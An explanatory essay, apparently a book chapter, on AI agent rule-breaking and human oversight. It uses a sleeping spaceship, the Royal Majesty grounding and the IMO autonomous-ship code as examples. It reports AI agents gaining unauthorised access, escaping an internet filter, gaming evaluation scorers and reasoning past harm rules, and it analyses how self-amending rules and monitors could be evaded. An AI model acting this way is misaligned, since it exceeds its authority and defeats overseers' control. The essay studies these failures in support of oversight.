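In its system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document that accompanies a model), OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol, an earlier model, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also tested realistic browsing and office tasks, which are closer to most agents' work than hacking tests, where one would expect rule-breaking. In these tasks, it found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take more access than it needed or get round controls. OpenAI sells both models and made the comparisons itself. A ship's owner could use the results to choose between the two models as crew, but not to estimate how often either would disobey her.

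In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

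Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do that kind of damage, so finding only four cases doesn't show near-perfect obedience. The search also looked only for severe cases, Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, and the earlier search had missed one case. Still, the result is decent evidence that such breaches are rare in Anthropic's own tests and training. All four cases came at least partly from a mistake about scope, which people had caused. They had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet.

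An AI system can fail to carry out its instructions without doing anything forbidden. When Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, it told Claude to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude found products people liked, but sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who asked, and lost money. It did what customers asked at the expense of the profit it was told to make. Some of this was incompetence, which is hard to distinguish from literal compliance when an agent can't calculate its own margins. A later version with better models and a second agent as chief executive did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*.

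Tests encourage literal compliance because an agent can score well without doing the intended work. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were largely trying to find ways to satisfy a scorer. The equivalent on a ship would be a crew that kept the number of recorded deaths in stasis low by changing what it counted as a death.

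Small failure rates also add up. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review the evidence on agents up to August 2026 and point out that a system that sometimes completes a task can be much less likely to succeed every time. If a thousand Operators each did one task a minute and kept to their limits in 99.9 per cent of tasks, the ship would have one breach a minute on average. Zhu and Cai conclude that the range of things agents can do has grown faster than the evidence that anyone can verify what they did.

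### Who decides what a rule covers

Whoever decides whether a rule applies to a case holds much of the rule's power. Mythos 5 could accept that it shouldn't harm people and still act as if this didn't apply, because it classified the people as simulated. Similarly, a ship's AI could keep a rule against endangering passengers but decide that someone in permanent stasis is no longer a passenger.

An agent in the middle of a task is a poor judge of this, because one answer lets it carry on and the other makes it stop. Since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked outright, the ship could send such questions to a separate agent with no part in the task. That agent would also need evidence that doesn't come from the first agent. Anthropic says its internal systems would have caught the July behaviour immediately, but it has acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed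 it, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified. Zhu and Cai count an agent's work as verifiable only if people can check it against evidence from outside the model's own account. For a question about the passengers, that evidence would have to come from inspecting the hold.

It also matters how the instructions treat actions they don't mention. If the crew may do anything that isn't forbidden, it decides what to do in those cases, and Astra's defence that an attack wasn't forbidden has some merit. A stricter default allows only what the owner has listed and leaves other decisions to her. AISI's rewritten instructions used the stricter default, which rules out that defence, but Astra still sometimes violated it. The stricter default also makes the agents less useful, because they have to ask the owner about every task she forgot to list.

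### A rule that lets machines write rules

Even perfect obedience wouldn't protect the passengers if the crew could change the orders. On the sleeping ship, SP29 makes every amendment binding, no matter who wrote it. AISI's tests cover limits that people wrote but not the power to rewrite them, so the case against SP29 is based on logic rather than experiments.

Without SP29, an agent seeking more power than the 1,000-watt cap allows has to stay under the cap or break the rule. SP29 lets it add a line exempting itself, then draw the power without breaking any rule. The same move works against any other rule in the system prompt, so the rules end up forbidding only what no agent able to amend them would try to do. An inspector who searched for violations would find none. Obedience makes matters worse, because the rest of the crew will follow the new line as faithfully as the old ones.

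SP1's rank above everything else doesn't fully protect it, because an amendment could make it ineffective without contradicting it. The amendment could define flourishing as survival in stasis, or name the agents who decide whether people are flourishing. Machines that wrote such an amendment would determine what SP1 means without changing its wording or rank.

Engineers might try to limit the damage by adding a rule that no amendment may change the first 28 rules. The new rule would have to protect itself as well, because if it can be amended, the agents can delete it and then delete the power cap. The American constitution arguably has the same gap. Article V protects each state's equal vote in the Senate but doesn't expressly protect the sentence that does so, and lawyers have argued over whether one amendment could repeal that protection and a second could then end the equal vote.

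Limiting the size of each change doesn't work either, unless something also limits the total. Suppose an amendment may raise the power cap by no more than 1 per cent, and each Operator makes one such amendment in the minute it runs. If the Operators run one after another, the cap doubles in 70 minutes and increases tenfold in under four hours.

SP91 relies on a large majority of Operators as a safeguard. A majority helps when the voters make different mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of systems with many agents. The safeguard is also weaker if the Coordinator can start new Operators, because it can then add voters.

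### Keeping amendment in human hands

The stated reason for SP29 is still good. Nobody can foresee two centuries of spaceflight, and a crew that had to wake somebody before changing a valve schedule would be unworkable. The machines can be free to change working procedures and to propose changes to the rules that govern those procedures. In an emergency, they might adopt a temporary rule that lapses unless a person renews it.

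It would be safer to divide amendments by what they affect than by whether they tighten or loosen a rule. If the machines could tighten rules on their own and needed a person only to loosen them, they could bar more agents from the hold and shut out the one agent that might have reported what was wrong there. The machines should have no power to change, in either direction, the rules on what people can see, what they can stop and who can amend the rules.

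Writing this limit down isn't enough, because an agent that ignores limits could ignore this one too. Zhu and Cai distinguish a model from its harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its instructions, holds its permissions and passes on its actions. A model's reasoning, however good, doesn't determine the permissions of the tools it uses. The rules are therefore safest in a part of the harness that the agents can't write to, where any change requires a key that a person holds. On a ship whose machines maintain all the hardware, including the lock, people would also need a copy of the original rules that the crew has never handled, to compare with the rules in use. A signed and dated history of the rules would also help honest agents. The Operator couldn't tell whether SP29 had existed a minute earlier, but it could have checked in such a history.

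The person with the key has to understand what she is approving. If an amendment takes ten minutes to judge, she can judge 48 in an eight-hour day, and a single proposal from each of a thousand Operators would take her 21 working days. The crew would have to send fewer proposals, and any she hadn't read would have to count as refused. Letting a machine answer for her would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. In AISI's simulation, Astra received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which handed the decision back to the agent that was asking. An owner who sets up such a reply to avoid interruptions creates a smaller version of SP29.

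People can also lose the power to amend the rules if the machines choose their own successors, even if the rules themselves stay the same. In AISI's simulation, the rate of completed attacks rose from zero to 6.3 per cent and then 29.2 per cent across three successive OpenAI models, so a limit that restrains one AI crew may not restrain the next. Replacing the crew therefore needs the same human approval as rewriting its orders. OpenAI's staff exercised that power over GPT-6.1 Astra, but no human on the sleeping ship had any part in creating its officers.

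## Whether people can still step in

Whoever holds the key to the ship's rules must also be able to use it well. An owner who knows her role, receives honest reports and has a working off switch can still make things worse when the crew wakes her in the middle of a reactor fault. She needs the skill and time to judge the fault, and automation tends to take both away.

### The work that automation leaves to people

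In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what was left for human operators in factories and on flight decks once machines did the routine work. Engineers often automate because they consider people slow and unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. So the operator, whom they didn't trust with the easy work, becomes responsible for noticing and handling the cases they couldn't automate.

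The operator also loses the practice that those cases require. A skilled person can steady a process with a few small adjustments, while someone out of practice overcorrects and then has to wait to see what happened. Even an experienced operator can lose this skill after years of watching a machine. Since people mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, they are out of practice when the work requires more skill than usual.

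They also need an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm hasn't had that time to prepare.

Staying alert doesn't solve this, because even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, according to laboratory studies. An alarm could replace the watcher, but somebody would have to notice if it failed. Keeping a log doesn't help much either, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can even hide a growing fault by correcting for it, until the fault is too big to correct.

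Bainbridge also pointed out that when a machine is given a job because it decides better or faster than a person could, the operator can't check its decisions by working them out herself. At best, she can judge whether the results look acceptable.

The plants of the early 1980s still had operators who had learned the work by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. On a two-century voyage, a ship's last hand-trained pilots would die long before it arrived unless they spent most of the journey in stasis, where they could not practice.

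Her remedies were modest. Operators would run the process by hand for a short time in each shift and get the rest of their practice on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least experience of failure, so those systems may also need the most spending on training, which companies are unlikely to welcome.

Automation can weaken human oversight without making things worse on average. Airliners have become both more automated and much safer since 1983. Bainbridge's argument is that the human backup may be weaker than it appears, and weakest in the systems that people trust most.

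### The *Royal Majesty*

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes how this happened on a real cruise ship. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which works out a position from the last known one using speed and compass heading. Its version did not account for wind or current.

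The autopilot kept steering by those estimates, and for about 34 hours nobody on the bridge noticed. At 10.25 pm on 10 June, the ship ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured none of the 1,509 people aboard, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The error grew by only half a mile an hour on average, and the officers had plenty of chances to catch it.

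| Possible check | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| GPS display | It showed the change of mode in a few small letters, which nobody noticed |
| GPS alarm | It sounded for about a second |
| Autopilot's own comparison | It compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning. Both used the same speed and compass data, so they agreed |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It worked throughout, but the officers kept it as a spare and didn't compare the two |
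| First buoy | An officer saw an object on radar where he expected the buoy. It was a different buoy |
| Second buoy | An officer never saw it, but told the master that the ship had passed it |
| Depth sounder | Its alarm was set to go off at zero metres |
| Lookouts | They reported unexpected lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The officer on watch didn't change course |

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the GPS, so each plot agreed with the last one. They resembled the operator Bainbridge describes, who fills in a log without learning anything from it. The master reached the bridge just as the ship went aground. He checked the Loran-C and saw at once that the GPS was wrong by at least 15 miles.

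Gaube and colleagues distinguish a handover, in which the AI fails or reaches its limits and a person takes control, from error detection, in which the person has to spot the mistake and decide whether to overrule the system. No handover alerted the officers. Their equipment kept running as if nothing were wrong, so the mistake would be caught only if someone doubted the equipment.

The investigators blamed the officers for relying too much on the automation and the officer on watch for ignoring the warning signs. They also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment. The accident shows that qualified people who are awake and have full authority, a working wheel and the correct position on a nearby screen can still fail to step in, though one case can't show how often this happens.

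### Experiments with human supervisors

Recent research on AI suggests that both skill and attention can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the tool arrived and 22.4 per cent in the months afterwards.

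These were experienced doctors, and the drop came within months rather than decades. But the study was observational, so the mix of patients, the workload or something else may have changed at the same time. It also measured only how the doctors performed without AI, so patients might still be better off overall if the tool is nearly always available.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied attention in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 CVs with help from an AI. Some knew their AI was very good, and others knew theirs was weaker. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV, followed its advice more readily and judged the candidates less accurately. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a competent agent gives the person in charge less reason to check.

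*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

For a ship whose machines are better than people at nearly everything, this suggests that a passenger who reviews every decision will do more harm than good, much as the third view of the voyage would predict. But most of these experiments scored ordinary decisions with a known right answer, and average accuracy on those doesn't measure everything an overseer might contribute. An overseer may still be worth having for one rare disaster, or for a choice between two planets that has no right answer until people say what they want.

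A designer might let the machine rule out the bad options and leave the person to choose among the rest. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos. When the drone got into trouble, such as in bad weather, a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

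A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine situations, the AI always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one.

People with a single action left made better and faster decisions than people with two, four or six. They also felt less responsible for the crash, thought they had contributed less to it and felt they knew less. The other three groups didn't differ significantly from one another in accuracy, speed or felt responsibility.

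The AI's help improved safety only once the person had nothing left to decide. Faas and colleagues accept that this raises the question of whether the law should require a human in such a role at all. But the set-up favoured the AI, because it made no mistakes in the nine situations that counted towards accuracy. If a real AI left only one action and it was the wrong one, the supervisor could do nothing useful. Participants could reject all the actions on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, and it couldn't have saved the drone.

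It is more troubling for passengers that people with two actions to choose from felt about as responsible as people with six. Somebody who wanted a passenger to be a mere figurehead could therefore offer her one sensible course and one absurd one, and she might well feel in command. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices, and say that oversight based on them shouldn't satisfy the law.

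The participants were novices who faced no real consequences, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. A professional might notice sooner that she had no real choice, though the example of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers suggests that she might not.

### More work than people can review

The drone's supervisors had one machine to watch. The title of a 2026 paper by He and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, states the broader problem. Suppose that agents on a ship propose 120 changes to its software each day, and that the people aboard can review 100. After fifty working days, 1,000 changes are waiting, which would take ten days to review. Reviewers can then let the ship wait, skim the changes, or approve them unread, and adding faster agents makes all three options worse.

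The numbers in real companies are much larger. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported having roughly 30,000 agents running at the same time. If each agent needed one human decision an hour, and each decision took a minute, 500 people would have to be making decisions at any given moment. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts would take 1,500 people. A minute is also not very long to judge an agent's work.

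People can still oversee the AI without approving everything as it happens. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, a developer might check whether the system is getting worse across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. The developer reads summaries covering days or weeks, so the number of individual decisions matters much less.

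On the ship, a few engineers could compare each month's repairs with the last and look closely only at what had changed. But this kind of review mainly prevents the next mistake, so it works well for a fault that wastes a little fuel every day and badly for a course change that the ship can make only once. The people aboard would need to identify the few one-time decisions in advance and make those themselves, while leaving routine work such as valve maintenance to the machines.

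### A human master for a crewless ship

Shipping regulators have already had to deal with a version of this problem, because cargo ships have started to sail with little or no crew. Scientific American's *High-Tech Ghost Ships Will Set Sail sans Sailors* (2020) described two early approaches. One company planned a fleet of survey ships that professional mariners would watch from land around the clock. Another project planned to send a small vessel across the Atlantic under an "AI Captain". People could check on it by satellite for much of the way, but the vessel would depend entirely on its AI wherever there was no signal.

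The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has written rules for autonomous ships. Under its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be aboard if anyone else is. A voyage may have several masters, but only one at a time.

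Many of the details deal with problems that Bainbridge described, or that the *Royal Majesty* ran into:

- The navigation system can't use a voyage plan, or change one, until the master has checked and approved it.
- The override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides.
- Each automated system should be able to detect whether it is still in the conditions it was designed for.
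- A ship that leaves its safe operating limits should enter a fallback state chosen beforehand, and should be able to alert the people in charge.
- Anyone who takes over command should first get enough time and information to understand the situation.
- The ship should keep records detailed enough to reconstruct its automated decisions, for at least 30 days.

The sleeping ship would fail nearly all of this, and the figureheads' wheel wouldn't count as an override.

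The code is less convincing on skill. Under the code, people who manage an autonomous ship should always be ready to take over from the machines "without risk to the outcome of the task." Bainbridge argues that people can't do this merely because they are told to. IMO asks for qualified operators, extra training, emergency drills and watches designed to keep people attentive. But it also lets a country count time in a control centre as time at sea when an operator renews a certificate, so a master could stay fully qualified for years without handling a ship in bad weather.

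A company can name a master without giving that person the information, time, authority or controls the job requires. The legal scholar Neves da Luz calls this danger a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. In that case, the name on the certificate shows who is responsible but not whether anyone is in control. A master who oversees several ships from one room and receives alarms from all of them could easily be in this position.

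Distance makes remote oversight harder for a spaceship than for a cargo ship. A cargo ship that loses contact with land can enter its fallback state and wait. A spaceship a hundred times as far from the Sun as Earth is would be almost 14 hours away by radio, so a master on Earth would wait nearly 28 hours for it to answer a question. The code's rule that the master should be wherever the people are makes even more sense on a spaceship than at sea.

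In late 2026, the code is still voluntary and covers only cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it took effect on 1 July 2026, after nearly a decade of discussions, trials and legal work. A binding version should follow by July 2030 and come into force in January 2032. Before then, countries are supposed to try the voluntary version and report what they learn.

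That trial period has no plan yet. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the working group ran out of time to discuss one, and the committee postponed the discussion until its next session, in December 2026. Several delegations called the timetable for the binding code unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead.

Neves da Luz thinks the trials should do more than count voyages that ended safely. He wants them to include poor connections, competing alarms from several ships and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He is probably right that regulators may learn more from a failed attempt to take control than from a hundred quiet crossings, since the *Royal Majesty* sailed off course for 34 hours without anyone on the bridge noticing before it ran aground.

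### The pauses at OpenAI

People have stepped in successfully too, and the clearest cases come from OpenAI, which shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and has twice stopped training its latest models. On 18 August 2026, about a month after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

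The September pause went further. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead links the decision to incidents over the summer.

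OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November, so the pause had presumably ended by then, at least for that model. The release doesn't show when training resumed or what made OpenAI confident enough to resume it.

These pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of Bainbridge. They also count against the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping, since OpenAI's rivals could have used the time to catch up. But two weeks is short, and a longer pause would be a harder test.

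Stopping a training run also takes much less skill than taking over from a machine. The staff didn't need to understand what the model was doing or do its work themselves. They could halt the run and think, and the delay put nobody in danger. Passengers in deep space can't safely halt the system that makes their air while they think. To step in, they would have to run it by hand or find another machine to run it.

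People also can't pause a system over a problem until they discover it. The August pause came after the attack on Hugging Face was over. OpenAI did better in September, when it stopped the run in which the agent had got out, but by then the agent had already reached the outside chatbot.

### The crew and the public

The people who stopped those runs work for OpenAI. Like a ship's crew, they have access to the engine room, some training and an employer who expects them to watch the machines. Most people affected by AI have none of these and are more like passengers, so the fact that OpenAI's staff stepped in doesn't show that the public can.

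Zhu and Cai make a similar distinction in their review of AI agents, noting that the people who hand a task to an agent, those who operate it and those who live with the results may be three different groups. They argue that the last group needs its own ways to find out what is happening, contest it and obtain a remedy. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Members of the public can't use the button themselves because it is on someone else's premises.

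Staff and the public can also disagree about which runs to stop. Staff may stop a run that threatens the company's reputation or its customers, while the public might want to stop one that is going very well for the company. The public most needs its own way to stop a run in cases of disagreement, because when both groups want the same run stopped, the staff's ability to stop it is enough.

The passengers on the *Royal Majesty* could do nothing about their course. They wouldn't have known anything was wrong, and the officers wouldn't have welcomed them on the bridge. After the grounding, a public body could question the officers, examine the equipment and publish what it found, and passengers could sue the cruise line or book with another one next time. All of this helped only because the passengers got home.

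The public also has some power over shipping before a voyage. The law of the sea requires each country to exercise effective control over the ships that fly its flag. Under the IMO code, a national authority or an organisation it recognises inspects and certifies an autonomous ship, and investigators can demand the ship's records. Countries where these ships call have some power too, and IMO records that one of them reaffirmed its right to regulate whether autonomous ships may enter its waters.

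Governments can also speak for people who are neither crew nor owners of the new ships. When the committee discussed the code, the Cook Islands spoke up for the many seafarers, especially from developing countries, who will need other work, and asked how the IMO would ensure a fair transition for them. The question didn't stop the code, and the report includes no answer.

The public has similar ways to influence AI companies, though they are less settled. Voters can choose governments that make and enforce laws, regulators can demand information, people who suffer harm can sue, and customers can switch to a competitor. Each has limits. The European duty to make human oversight possible doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and Australia's planned law on reporting incidents is due the same year. Courts usually act after the damage is done. Losing one customer makes little difference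 to a large company, and if most of the economy runs on AI, switching only changes whose AI the customer depends on.

These levers are also slow. Agents took about three days to carry out the attack on Hugging Face, while the binding code for ships is more than five years away. The public can't stop an incident at that speed. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that needs designated and trained people, which rules out the public as a whole. But the public can decide who those people are and what they must be able to do. It can require a company to keep enough trained staff, test its off switch, let in inspectors it didn't choose, and tell outsiders promptly when something goes wrong.

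Handing work to AI doesn't by itself end the public's control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people may keep control as long as they hold effective decision rights, can replace the systems they rely on, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. People in democracies have all of these to some degree. The ability to replace systems probably needs the closest attention, because people can lose the skills to take over, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned, and this can happen without any change in the law.
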